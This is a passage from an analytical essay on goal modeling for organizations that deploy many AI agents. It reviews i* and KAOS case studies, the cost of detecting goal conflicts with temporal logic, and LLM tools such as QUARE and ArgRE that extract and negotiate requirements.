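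Decomposition remains a serious problem because people typically used it for things that help achieve a goal but don't guarantee it. For example, several people broke down the goal of making financial information more accurate into acquiring a reporting system that records sales. Such a system would help, but the figures for outstanding debt could still be wrong. In the shop, having the support agent ask for sharper photos helps get valid claims paid, whereas logging, validating and paying them on time guarantees it. A diagram that uses the same symbol for both kinds of link would lead the owner to believe that some steps guarantee a goal when they only help.

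The mistakes may come partly from the language's loose definition of decomposition as dividing one intention into several. KAOS requires that the subgoals guarantee the goal, and people who learn that rule might do better. The agency's six architects used decomposition as intended, perhaps because Engelsman reviewed their models every two weeks. But most people who used it in their homework made mistakes, so a course alone may not be enough to teach refinement, even to experienced professionals.

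### Merging models at a counselling charity

Kids Help Phone, a Canadian charity, counsels children by phone and online. Around 2004 it also ran a bulletin board where children posted questions and usually got an answer within 24 to 48 hours. Many children wanted faster replies. The counsellors wanted to ask the children questions too, and the service had to stay anonymous, safe and affordable. A group at the University of Toronto used i* to analyze which new internet services would meet these needs.

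In *Do Viewpoints Lead to Better Conceptual Models?* (2005), Easterbrook, Yu and colleagues used this project to compare two ways of modeling. Five graduate students worked from about 140 pages of interviews with 14 people, including the chief executive, counsellors and fundraisers. Two students built one model of the whole organization. The other three modeled different people's views separately and then tried to merge them, in the hope of exposing hidden assumptions and disagreements.

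Merging improved the students' understanding of the charity, but it took so long that they never finished the merged model. Easterbrook and colleagues concluded that the process of merging was more important than the merged model. The students were researchers on the project and judged their own understanding, and Yu had created i*, so the evidence is encouraging at best.

Khatwani, Jin and colleagues (2017) at the University of Cincinnati repeated the comparison in *Advancing viewpoint merging in requirements engineering*, using 134 short descriptions of what users wanted from the university's digital archive. Experts on the archive, rather than the modelers, judged the results. Separate models again gave a richer understanding. Software made for i* also saved time compared with the general drawing program the Toronto students had used.

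A company could do the same with its agents for sales and finance. Each manager would write down the goals of their own agent, and the two would then merge their models. They would probably discover early on that they disagree about discounts. If the benefit comes from the merging, the managers should do this work themselves, even if an AI could produce the finished model more cheaply.

### When diagrams become too large

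The charity's models were enormous. Leica (2005), in *Scalability Concepts for i* Modelling and Analysis*, a thesis from the same project, compares one of its 14 diagrams with the meeting scheduler that often serves as a teaching example:

| | Meeting scheduler | Charity's services |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 3 | 9 |
| Goals | 5 | 24 |
| Softgoals | 7 | 185 |
| Tasks | 15 | 130 |
| Resources | 2 | 9 |
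| Links of all kinds | 40 | 583 |

The diagram has three times as many actors and more than 14 times as many links. Of these links, 320 are parts of dependencies between actors, an average of about 36 per actor.

Leica cites research in which novices could handle only about seven items at once. Experts can handle more, and cutting a diagram to that size may even hinder them. The group therefore kept the large models for its own analysis and made small diagrams about a few concerns, or plain lists of issues, for the charity's staff. The staff found these less intimidating, and their corrections were very useful.

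This seems to contradict the CEDITI managers' close reading of goal models. But CEDITI's software let people browse a model piece by piece, and a KAOS model is close to a tree, so a reader can hide every branch below a goal. An i* model is a network that shows goals and relationships between actors in a single diagram, with no obvious parts to hide. Trees don't solve the whole problem, though. Leica notes that the developers of another tree-structured method also had difficulty with complex cases.

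Leica's own solution is to extract only the part of a model relevant to a question. To compare two services, the analyst starts from a task such as "use a central database", follows its effects upward to every affected goal, and hides the rest. To examine one goal, the analyst works downward and keeps everything that contributes to it. The shop's owner could use the first method before changing an agent's instruction and the second after a goal has failed. The first method leaves out other tasks that affect the same goals, so the owner can't tell from it alone whether a goal will be met.

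An industrial test found similar difficulties at a smaller size. Estrada, Martínez Rebollar and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the i* Framework in a Model-Based Software Generation*, worked with Care Technologies, a company that generates software automatically from models. Eight analysts in three separate teams used i* on real projects for managing technical meetings, golf tournaments and car rentals. One team consisted of i* experts, one had limited knowledge of the method and one had none. After nine months, the analysts agreed on these ratings:

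| Rating | Feature |
|---|---|
| Well supported | expressing how an organization works, suitability for different fields |
| Not well supported | refinement, getting the same model from different people, managing complexity, tracing elements between models |
| Not supported | modules, reuse, scaling |

The car rental models were the largest, averaging 13 actors, 143 dependencies and 219 internal activities. So the analysts rated scaling as unsupported after working with about a dozen actors. They traced this mainly to the lack of modules. Every business process was in the same diagram, at the same level of detail, with no marked boundaries between processes. Adding a process could affect everything already modeled, and the analysts could not easily reuse part of one model in another.

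Analysts also modeled the same situation differently. When a golfer paid to enter a tournament, some recorded a task the golfer had to carry out, and others recorded a payment the organizer needed. The difference would matter little in a diagram used for discussion, but if software turned the model into instructions for AI agents, the first version would prescribe how to pay and the second would leave the method open.

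Estrada and colleagues chose the features for their relevance to generating software, and the ratings are the opinions of eight people. Still, one of the researchers was John Mylopoulos, who had helped develop a method based on i*, so the group had no obvious reason to be harsh. The group also valued how i* exposes an actor on whom too many others depend. A model of the shop would show at once that the fraud agent, the claims agent and every customer with a held claim depend on one employee who doesn't work weekends.

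As a remedy, Estrada and colleagues proposed putting each organizational unit in its own module and letting units depend on one another only through defined interfaces. The shop's refund module would take in a claim and return a payment or a reason for refusing the claim. The delivery team would need to know only this and could ignore the four agents inside the module. Goals such as data security and a shared budget would still apply to all the modules, and somebody would have to check them for the whole organization.

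### Keeping a model up to date

Leica points out that when information is spread over many diagrams and the software can't track changes, the modeler alone has to keep them consistent. With 14 diagrams, renaming one task can mean searching through all of them. None of these projects followed its model for years after delivery, so we don't know from them how quickly a goal model becomes wrong. It probably happens quickly, because van Lamsweerde says one reason companies avoid this kind of work is that people see requirements documents as big, complex and outdated.

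According to Carvallo and Franch, a few experienced consultants usually do most of the early modeling, while the organization's own staff mainly supply information. When the consultants leave, the organization loses the people who know how to change the model.

Organizations with AI agents will have to update their models more often than CEDITI's customers did. A planned change to a steel plant's production system takes months, but someone can change an agent's instruction in a minute, perhaps without knowing that a goal model exists. The shop could reduce this risk by generating the agents' instructions from the model, as CEDITI generated its documents. An employee who wanted the support agent to behave differently would then have to change the model first, and would see which goals the change affected.

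These costs may help explain why goal models are not more common. *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?* (Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) examined the gap between research on these methods and industrial practice. Practitioners "don't appear to be entirely convinced yet", according to Chuniversiteit's blog post about the paper, which has the same title. Researchers are still interested. A later survey by Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues (2019) covers the 246 most-cited papers in the field, though the number of papers doesn't show how many companies use the methods.

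Van Lamsweerde's explanation is that a company has to pay for the model before it knows whether the project will succeed, and can't easily measure the benefit afterwards. An organization with AI agents can measure this benefit somewhat more easily, because it can count late refunds before and after it changes the agents' goals.

### Many copies or many kinds

None of these projects modeled thousands of agents. Whether that matters depends on how many different sets of goals the agents have.

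Suppose the shop grows until it needs 500 copies of each of its four AI agents, 2,000 in all, and every copy of the support agent has the same instructions. The original 30 goals still apply, because "log every valid claim within an hour" doesn't depend on how many agents do the logging. The modeler has to add only a few goals about the copies:

- each claim has exactly one support agent, one claims agent, one payments agent and one fraud agent at a time
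- if a copy stops working, another takes over its claims within 30 minutes
- all copies together stay within the daily budget for language models

The first of these follows the KAOS rule that only one agent may control a variable. Whichever copy of the claims agent has a claim controls that claim's "approved" field. The model now has 33 goals, and at the CEDITI rate the three new ones take half a day to a day and a half.

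Running many copies of an agent makes rare problems common. Suppose a boundary condition arises once in 10,000 claims. A shop that processes 160 claims a day would see it about every two months, and the owner could handle it personally. With 500 times as many claims, it would arise eight times a day.

Copies of an agent can also interfere with each other, which would not be visible in a diagram with a single "sales agent". If two copies negotiate with the same customer and each has the goal of closing the deal, they may underbid each other until no profit margin is left. A modeler should therefore draw two copies of any agent whose copies can affect the same customer, record or budget.

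The cost is completely different if 2,000 employees each write instructions for an agent of their own. In model E, the CEDITI model with the fewest goals per agent, there are 3.4 for each. At that ratio, 2,000 different agents need about 6,900 goals, which is roughly 20 medium-sized projects. The same arithmetic applies to the 150,000 agents that Gartner expects in a large firm:

| Agents | Different sets of instructions | Goals | Human effort |
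|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 33 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,900 | 5 to 14 person-years |
| 150,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 9 to 25 person-months |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | 510,000 | 400 to 1,000 person-years |

These figures assume that effort grows in proportion to the number of goals and that people do all the work at the pace of 2004. The first assumption is probably too optimistic for the largest models, since the charity's links grew much faster than its actors. But even a large error would not change the comparison, because the third row describes a model about the size of the one CEDITI built, and nobody has built one close to the size of the fourth.

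Upkeep follows the same pattern. If each set of instructions changes twice a year and each change takes half an hour to model, the shop's four roles take four hours a year, while the 2,000 individual agents take 2,000 hours, about one full-time job.

Agents that start as copies may diverge. If an agent remembers what its user has told it, after a few months its behavior depends partly on instructions that no modeler has seen. A company that gives every employee the same personal agent could therefore start in the third row of the table and drift toward the fourth.

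The company can limit this by controlling what individual instructions can change. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 personal agents may only read documents and write drafts for their owners, while 200 can spend money or alter shared records. The company can cover the 1,800 with one goal, that they change nothing outside their owner's files, and enforce it through access permissions. It must still model the other 200 individually, which takes about 690 goals and 6 to 16 person-months. This reduces the work only if owners read the drafts before sending them. Otherwise, a draft can still promise a customer a discount that the owner never approved.

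## How checking grows with the number of goals

The human effort of modeling grows roughly in proportion to the number of goals, but the number of possible clashes grows much faster. If a company has 100 agents with five different goals each, the 500 goals form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three.

Only 1,000 of the pairs consist of two goals of the same agent, so a company that checks each agent's instructions separately for contradictions covers less than 1% of the pairs. The rest involve two agents, and different people may have written their instructions.

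### Why pairs are not enough

Three people at the shop could each add a sensible goal:

- The owner wants valid claims paid within 24 hours.
- The accountant wants an employee to approve every refund over $500.
- Whoever plans the shifts wants no employee to work at weekends.

Any two of these goals are compatible, but all three conflict when a customer submits a valid claim for $600 after the employees have left on Friday. If weekend work were allowed, an employee could approve the refund on Saturday. If large refunds needed no approval, the payments agent could send it while everyone is at home. If there were no 24-hour limit, the customer could wait until Monday. As with the shop's $40 budget for language models, comparing the goals two at a time would not reveal the conflict.

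Researchers in automated planning call a smallest group of conflicting goals a minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the kids to a match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so these two goals form the subset, and giving up shopping would not help. In the shop example, the smallest group has three goals, and giving up any one of them resolves the conflict.

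A program given all 500 goals at once would miss clashes among smaller groups of goals, because a situation counts as a boundary condition only if dropping any single goal removes the clash. The Friday claim meets this requirement for the three goals above. If the modeler adds a fourth goal, such as logging every claim within an hour, the Friday claim no longer counts, because the first three goals still clash without the fourth.

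A redundant goal does even more damage. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* proves that a set of goals has no boundary condition if one of them follows from the others and the domain properties. A modeler who enters "never pay an unapproved claim" once for each of two agents has created such a set. A correct program would then report no divergences, even if the goals had many.

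More helpfully, the same paper also proves that a boundary condition for three or more goals is also one for two of them, provided that the modeler treats the rest as facts. In the shop, the 24-hour limit and the accountant's rule clash as a pair once the free weekend counts as a fact. After removing duplicates, a company could look for larger clashes pair by pair, but every check would have to include all 500 goals.

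### What a single check costs

Every check can be reduced to deciding whether some course of events satisfies a given set of formulas. For linear temporal logic, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. All known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formulas.

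One reason is that short formulas can describe very long sequences of events. For example, a page of simple rules can describe a 20-digit binary counter that goes up by one at every step. The counter passes through 1,048,576 states before it repeats, so a goal about what happens when it is full concerns an event about a million steps away. The shop's rules don't count like this, and many real checks finish quickly, but nobody can promise in advance that a check will finish quickly when 100 different people write the goals.

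Deciding whether an agent can guarantee its goals whatever its surroundings do is harder still. The two mine-pump goals can hold together, but no controller can guarantee both, because the mine can produce water and gas at the same time. To establish a guarantee, a program has to find a rule of behavior that works for every possible sequence of events. This is like finding a winning strategy for White in chess, whereas checking that the goals can hold together is like finding one game that White wins.

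Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that the time for this check can grow doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. When n rises from 5 to 6, 2ⁿ rises from 32 to 64, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ rises from about 4 billion to about 18 quintillion.

Software that tries to build a controller for the mine reports only that none exists. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* that a boundary condition can explain why.

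Testing one candidate boundary condition takes one check for the clash, one for each goal that the program drops, and two to make sure that the candidate is not just the negation of the goals. That is 24 checks for 21 goals. For 500 goals it would be 503, each on a formula that includes nearly every goal in the company.

### How far the programs have come

Degiovanni and colleagues timed their 2016 tableau method on nine small specifications, and it took between 0.2 and 11.7 seconds. The three specifications they describe as more complex had only three to five formulas each. Building the graph took nearly all the time, especially when several goals required something to happen eventually.

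For the ambulance service, the method found one boundary condition, with 42 literals (basic statements or their negations) and 58 logical operators. Hardly anyone could read such a formula, let alone use it to tell a dispatcher what to look out for. Degiovanni and colleagues count readability among the most important problems they still have to solve.

Later programs search for boundary conditions instead of deriving them from a graph. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that starts with pieces of the goals, combines and changes them at random, and keeps the formulas that come closest to meeting the definition. Zhong and colleagues noticed that many boundary conditions differ by only a symbol or two, so their program makes one small change at a time and moves to the best result. The 2022 paper on syntax and semantics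 presents two methods, one that rewrites the negated goals and one that combines automata (diagrams of states and the steps between them).

The results differ considerably between two of the specifications that researchers have used to test these programs. The ambulance service specification has five goals, while the one for a bus that connects the parts of a microcontroller has 21 goals and six domain properties.

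| Method | Ambulance service | Microcontroller bus |
|---|---|---|
| Tableau, 2016 | 12 seconds | nothing within 3 hours |
| Genetic search, 2018 | 26 minutes, in 3 of 10 runs | 2 hours, in 6 of 10 runs |
| Local search, 2021 | 1.2 seconds | nothing within an hour |
| Rewriting, 2022 | 0.02 seconds | not tested |
| Automata, 2022 | 0.05 seconds | not tested |

The times for the two search methods are the average times to find the first boundary condition. The slowest search in the 2018 tests took more than nine hours on a specification with one goal and six domain properties, so the number of goals is only a rough guide to the difficulty.

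The results also depend on who runs the test. The tableau program's developers got a result for the ambulance service in 12 seconds, but when Zhong and colleagues ran the program, it found nothing within three hours. The genetic search's developers had at least some success with all 16 specifications, but *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* reports that the search found nothing for six of them, including both in the table. Different settings may explain this, but a company cannot count on getting the published times with its own goals.

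Some apparent successes may also be mistakes. Zhong and colleagues reported boundary conditions for 15 of the 16 specifications within an hour. According to the 2022 paper, two of those 15, a lift controller and a load balancer, cannot have boundary conditions because they contain redundant goals. The paper attributes an earlier program's boundary conditions for these two to a bug in the checking software, which Zhong and colleagues also used.

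The rewriting method is more than 1,000 times faster than the previous best because it hardly has to search. It only narrows one part of the statement that at least one goal fails, so its results, like the longer mine-pump formula, barely show what causes the clash. The automata method gives clearer conditions, each describing a single course of events. But it took up to 284 seconds, and it found no conditions for the cash machine or the railway crossing, although other methods found some.

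### Too many results

A faster search can leave people with more conditions to read. For the ambulance service, whose specification has five goals, Zhong and colleagues' program found about 12,000 boundary conditions in an hour. About 133 remained after they removed every condition that was only a special case of another.

The 2021 paper on the contrasty metric offers a better filter. It takes one boundary condition, removes the circumstances that another already covers, and tests whether the rest is still a boundary condition. If not, the two describe the same clash, and an engineer needs to see only one. For the mine pump, the genetic search found about 41 conditions on average. The older filter left between four and five, and the new one left between one and two. In the paper's example, the only condition left is high water and methane occurring together, which a person would also have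 written. When the researchers built the filter into the search, the program avoided most duplicates from the start and ran up to ten times faster.

Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, instead rank boundary conditions by likelihood. Since engineers may not know how often methane occurs, the method treats all events as equally likely. It counts the sequences of events of a given length in which the condition first arises at the last step, then divides by the number of sequences of that length that the domain properties allow. Degiovanni and colleagues tested the method on six specifications of two to five formulas.

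For high water with methane, this share falls from 22% after one step to 2% after ten, while a more complicated condition stays at about 6%. Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues therefore advise engineers to deal with the complicated condition first. This advice looks wrong, because the share falls mainly when water and methane have already coincided before the tenth step, as they usually have, and earlier coincidences don't count. An engineer who followed the ranking would put off dealing with a clash that is almost certain to happen soon under the method's own assumptions. The paper on the contrasty metric criticizes the ranking for another reason, which is that in its mine-pump example, four of the five circumstances covered by the top-ranked condition simply break one of the goals.

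The shop's records are a better source than either ranking, because the shop can use them to count how often a valid claim comes from a flagged account. Treating all events as equally likely would mean assuming that about half of all accounts are flagged.

The largest specification in these tests has 21 goals, about as many as four agents with five goals each. A company with 500 goals could check them in groups of three rather than all at once, and spread the work over many computers. At 12 seconds per group, checking all 20.7 million groups would take nearly eight years on one computer but only about three days on 1,000. If one group in a thousand produced a boundary condition, someone would have to read 20,700 of these formulas. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

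### Leaving out time

Software can handle far larger models if their goals don't mention time. Chi Mai Nguyen, Roberto Sebastiani, Paolo Giorgini and John Mylopoulos report in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (2018) that their software scales well to models with thousands of elements. In a constrained goal model, each goal either holds or does not. The modeler can attach numbers such as costs to goals and refinements, limit the totals, and state preferences. A solver then looks for a choice of refinements that achieves the required goals within the limits, at the lowest cost if the modeler asks.

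The basic problem is easier than the temporal one because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which is only a list of which statements hold, plus a few sums. A temporal solution can be a course of events with a million steps. Finding a solution to the basic problem can still take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers for this kind of problem work very well in practice.

The shop could use such a model to choose between a weekend reviewer and an automatic check for large refunds, given their costs and a monthly budget. It could also enter the daily budget for language models and have the solver do the arithmetic.

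But the model loses the order of events. "Approve a claim, then pay it" and "pay a claim, then approve it" both become "the claim is approved and paid". The model also can't distinguish a flag that arrives before the claim from one that arrives an hour after it, although the two cases needed different repairs. A deadline can appear as a number, so the solver can add 1, 19 and 4 hours, but it can't detect that nobody is at work for most of the 19.

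A constrained goal model can record that two goals conflict, and the solver will then avoid choosing both. But the solver doesn't identify the circumstances in which they would conflict. A company could therefore use temporal logic on small groups of goals to find the conflicts, then enter these in one large model to see which combination of repairs its resources allow.

### Clashes between telephone features

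Telephone companies had a similar problem long before AI agents. They kept adding features to their networks, and different teams developed them separately. With call waiting, a person who is already on the phone hears a tone when a second call arrives. With call forwarding, the second call goes to another number. Each feature works well alone, but the two conflict under a boundary condition, which is that someone calls a busy customer who has both.

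Two features can also clash when no customer has both. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number. A child calls a friend, whose phone forwards the call to that number. The block checks only the number the child dialed, so the call goes through. The shop's agents could undermine a block on refunds in a similar way. The payments agent refuses to send a refund to a flagged account, but the support agent apologizes for the delay with store credit, which the customer spends that evening.

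Amy Felty and Kedar Namjoshi described telephone features in temporal logic in 2003 and used software to look for outright contradictions. Degiovanni and colleagues made this work one of their test cases. The case has two goals and three domain properties, but the genetic search found a boundary condition in only three of ten runs.

In 1998, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave at AT&T proposed an alternative to comparing every feature with every other. Each call would pass through a chain of features, whose order would decide which feature acts on the call first. A company can do the same with agents, for example by letting the fraud agent see every claim before the payments agent does. A chain makes the result of a clash predictable, but somebody still has to choose the right order. It also helps only if everything passes through it, and the store credit in the example bypassed it.

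### Checking less

Most of the 20.7 million groups of three don't need checking. Two sets of goals cannot clash if they share no variable or resource and no domain property connects them. If each set can be met alone, both can be met together. For example, the agents that handle refunds and the agents that write job advertisements probably have little to clash over.

The savings are large even if the sets are not very small:

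| What the company checks | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 500 goals together | 124,750 | 20.7 million |
| 25 unconnected sets of 20 goals | 4,750 | 28,500 |
| Four kinds of agent with five goals each | 190 | 1,140 |
| The same, with two copies of each kind | 780 | 9,880 |
| One new goal in a set of 20 | 20 | 190 |

The modeler has to look for connections between goals in the domain properties as well as in the wording of the goals. A program that grouped goals only by their variables would put refunds and the freeze in different sets and never compare them, because only a domain property connects the two.

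A shared budget also connects goals, because nearly every agent uses a language model that costs money. This could put all 500 goals back into one set. The company can avoid this by giving each set a fixed share of the budget, like the shop's limit of $10 for each agent, but one group of agents may then run out of money while another has some left.

If the 100 agents are 25 copies each of four kinds, the modeler can check two copies of each kind. This reveals clashes like the one between sales agents who underbid each other, but it can miss conflicts that depend on a total. For example, if each copy may reserve 40% of the stock, the conflict appears only with a third copy. For goals like this, the modeler should multiply the amount each copy may use by the actual number of copies.

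After a full check, the modeler needs to recheck only what a change can affect. Weakening a goal cannot create a new clash, because every course of events that met the old goal also meets the new one. The modeler only has to check that the subgoals still guarantee the goal above them. Strengthening a goal can create a clash, so the modeler has to compare the new version with the other goals in its set.

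Robinson and colleagues warn that one change request can lead to a cascade of others before the requirements are consistent again. Each repair is itself a change, so the modeler has to repeat the check until no more repairs are needed.

A changed fact may need a wider check than a changed goal. If the shop switches from sending refunds straight to customers' cards to sending them through customer accounts, the freeze now applies to refunds even though nobody has edited an instruction. Two previously unrelated sets of goals have become one.

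## Having language models write and check goal models

A language model can read every instruction in a company, and every change to its payment system, faster than any human modeler. By CEDITI's figures, software that could do the modeling, write up the interviews and study the other sources, all to a good standard, would save more than half of the human effort. Researchers have tested several programs that do parts of this work, mostly with language models that were old by late 2026.

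### Getting goals from interviews and documents

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, had GPT-4o read transcripts of 34 interviews about websites and apps. Students on a graduate course in requirements engineering had interviewed one another, and each interviewer had listed the goals that came up. The program works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads four turns of the conversation at a time and lists the goals it finds. It goes through each interview ten times, because each run misses different goals.
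2. Other software groups goals with similar wording and keeps one from each group at random.
3. GPT-4o adds two or three broader goals that nobody mentioned and links goals that refine one another.

The interviewers had listed 249 goals. The program found 173 of them, or 69%, and 30 others that the interviewers had not listed. Sharfuddin and Breaux report a match of 62%, which is apparently the 173 shared goals divided by the 279 that either the interviewers or the program found.

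All but two of the extra goals were in the transcripts, so the program can catch things that an interviewer overlooks. In one of the two errors, a student mentioned being unable to save or read posts offline, and the program turned this obstacle into a goal, "Save and read posts when offline". A human modeler might have done the same, since negating a complaint is a recommended way to find goals, but would then have asked the student whether it mattered.

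The second step can lose goals, because a group sometimes contains several different ones. In the shop, for example, "pay approved claims" and "pay only approved claims" have almost the same wording. If the program kept only one, the model would no longer show that they clash when the claims agent withdraws an approval.

Sharfuddin and Breaux tested the links by labeling 550 pairs of goals. GPT-4o had linked 300 of the pairs, 227 of them correctly, and had missed links in 80 of the other 250. Different runs sometimes even gave opposite answers about which of two goals refined the other. The task was hard for people too. When the two researchers first labeled 50 pairs independently, their agreement was only 0.29 on the kappa scale, and it rose to 0.71 after they wrote four rules for doubtful cases.

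These links are also weaker than refinement in KAOS because each one connects a goal to a single subgoal. The model therefore cannot show that logging, validating and paying a claim together guarantee the refund. Sharfuddin and Breaux leave conflicts, obstacles and responsible agents to future work.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) starts from software documentation instead. GPT-4 lists the people who will use a system, then their high-level goals, then the low-level goals under those. After each step, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, scores the result out of ten. If the score is below 8.5, GPT-4 tries again with Llama's criticism in its prompt, up to three times.

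The researchers tested the program on four projects, for which they had compiled reference lists with 82 low-level goals in total. In the best setting, the program's precision on these goals (the share of its list that was correct) was 0.78, and its recall (the share of the reference list it found) was 0.51. The "61% accuracy" that Arnaudo and colleagues report combines the two.

Software calculated these scores by comparing wording, so a recall of 0.51 does not mean that the program found 51% of the goals. A correct goal in different words loses points, while "pay within 4 days" would probably get nearly full marks when the correct goal is "pay within 4 hours".

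Recall also varied widely between projects. With worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Project | Low-level goals in the reference list | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| London Ambulance Service | 10 | 0.68 |
| City repair reports | 18 | 0.61 |
| Hospital management | 20 | 0.56 |
| Genetics tool | 34 | 0.25 |

The program found a smaller share of the goals in projects that had more goals. Four projects are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4's training data probably included some of the many papers about the ambulance service. Still, the result is discouraging for a company with hundreds of goals. Newer models would very likely find more of the goals.

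Arnaudo and colleagues told the models to list only functional goals, meaning services that the system provides, because the number of other goals could become unmanageable. In the shop, a program with the same instruction would list logging and paying claims but leave out the daily budget, data security and fair treatment. The omitted goals bind every agent and cause many of the conflicts.

For the city's repair reports, the program also added goals that were not on the reference list, about registering and managing user accounts. Nearly every website has such goals, so a tired reader could easily approve them without asking whether this city wants residents to register.

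### QUARE: one agent for each quality

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, give the neglected qualities to separate agents. Five agents speak for safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, and ethical and legal responsibility. All of them run on GPT-4o mini and read the same project description. The program then does the following:

1. Each agent writes requirements from its own point of view.
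2. Software compares the wording of the requirements in pairs and flags pairs with a similarity above 0.85.
3. A language model labels each flagged pair as redundant, competing for a resource, or logically incompatible.
4. The agents discuss each conflict for up to three rounds of proposals, criticism and revision.
5. The program merges near-duplicates into a KAOS model with three levels and checks that no goal is its own subgoal.
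6. A final step compares the model with industry standards.

In a design for a self-driving car, the safety agent allowed 500 milliseconds for combining sensor readings so that the car could check them thoroughly, but the efficiency agent demanded a limit of 30 milliseconds. They agreed on a fast method that takes at most 30 milliseconds and handles at least 99% of cases. Anomalies get a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds in the background while the car plans with the fast result.

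An engineer might well have chosen the same solution, but it lets the car drive for half a second on a reading that looked wrong. The car makes ten plans a second, so the 99% figure allows this to happen once every ten seconds on average. That figure came from the efficiency agent, which had rejected 95%. The person responsible for the car's safety should make this decision, but might never notice it in the merged requirement. A program could make it easier to see by showing the original requirements next to the merged one and stating what each side gave up.

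Comparing wording worked here because both requirements were about the same delay. "Pay valid claims within 24 hours" and "no money leaves a flagged account" share few words, so the software might never pass this pair to the language model. Comparing pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three goals.

Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five project descriptions of 58 to 323 words. They compared it with a single agent, the five agents working without negotiation, and two earlier programs, MARE and iReDev. Neither program had public code, so they rebuilt both, using language models in place of iReDev's human reviewers.

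QUARE produced an average of 35 requirements per project, compared with 14 for the single agent and 24 and 28 for the rebuilt programs. The three shortest descriptions had at most 72 words and contained five requirements each, so the agents must have made up most of the rest based on similar systems. A goal model written this way can read well but describe the organization wrongly. From a short description of Kids Help Phone, a language model could guess that the service should be anonymous, but probably not that the counsellors want to ask the children questions.

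QUARE's models covered 98% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, compared with 48% for each rebuilt program. But only QUARE had a step for checking standards, and a language model judged the coverage and counted partial matches.

QUARE found 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. It resolved 25% of them, while MARE resolved 67% of its own, so QUARE resolved about 20% more in total. It recorded the rest for people to review and passed them to the merging step, which weighs the five qualities equally by default. QUARE's finished models all got a perfect score for logical consistency, but so did those of the rebuilt programs. The check detects only contradictory numbers and yes-or-no statements, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the conflicts are gone.

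Most of the quality scores came from a language model. Two people also rated 74 requirements without knowing which program had written them, and they saw much smaller differences:

| Criterion, rated from 1 to 5 | QUARE's lead over the better rebuilt program, model's ratings | The same, people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be tested | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| The requirements are feasible | 1.24 | 0.03 |

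### ArgRE: deciding by formal argument

A manager who has to approve merged requirements will want to know the reasons for them. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore added formal argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. ArgRE detects conflicts the same way QUARE does, but it treats every proposal, objection and revision as an argument that can attack others. An objection attacks a proposal, and a revision attacks both the version it replaces and the objection it answers.

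The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all under attack from accepted arguments, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the car, the negotiation looks like this:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A: safety proposes 500 milliseconds | nothing |
| B: efficiency objects and demands 30 | A |
| C: safety proposes a fast and a thorough method | A and B |
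| D: efficiency objects to the details | C |
| E: safety revises the details | C and D |
| F: efficiency accepts | B |

Nothing attacks E or F, so the program accepts both. E defeats C and D, and F defeats B. That defeats both of A's attackers, B and C, so the program accepts A again, even though both sides had given up the original 500-millisecond proposal. Cheng and colleagues regard A as a record of the original intent and rely on the later merging step to keep E as the actual requirement. If that step fails to group A with E, the final model contains both. Having each revision attack every earlier version would prevent this.

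E also stands because no agent objected to it before the negotiation ended. The theory determines exactly which arguments survive a given set of attacks, but the attacks are generated by language models. If no agent knows that refunds go out through customers' accounts, none will use this to attack the freeze, and the freeze will be accepted.

ArgRE also has a detector for clashes between requirements from separate negotiations. It adds a clash only if the language model reports a confidence of at least 0.85, and in the main tests it added none. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5, it added 18 clashes in the car project, but they did not report how many were real conflicts. Of ArgRE's detectors, an organization would need this one most, because people are least likely to notice clashes between goals that different teams negotiated.

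The tests used the same five projects and also compared ArgRE with a version that had no formal argumentation. Adding argumentation reduced the coverage of standards from 98% to 85%, mostly because the program dropped earlier versions that contained the only match for a clause. Three people rated how well each version justified 21 requirements, giving ArgRE 4.32 out of 5 and the version without argumentation 3.07. But they saw ArgRE's argument graph and explanations and only the final list from the other version, so ArgRE was almost certain to score higher. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, and the program could trace just 41% of the accepted requirements all the way back to a proposal.

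ArgRE's treatment of deadlocks is more useful. In another test on the car, the fast method and a limit on power consumption attacked each other. Under the cautious rule, the program accepted neither requirement and flagged the gap for a person. Under the permissive rule, it kept the fast method and deferred the power limit, because it ranked efficiency above sustainability. A company should probably use the cautious rule for any conflict that affects money or safety, since a manager then has to make the choice. A person can also remove an attack and see the new result in under a second, though Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested this with practitioners.

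### Looking for disagreement between models

Conflicts can also show up when language models handle cases that force a choice, without any goal model. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used this to look for faults in the documents that tell models how to behave. The researchers came from Anthropic and several other organizations. They made and tested their cases as follows:

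1. From a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs.
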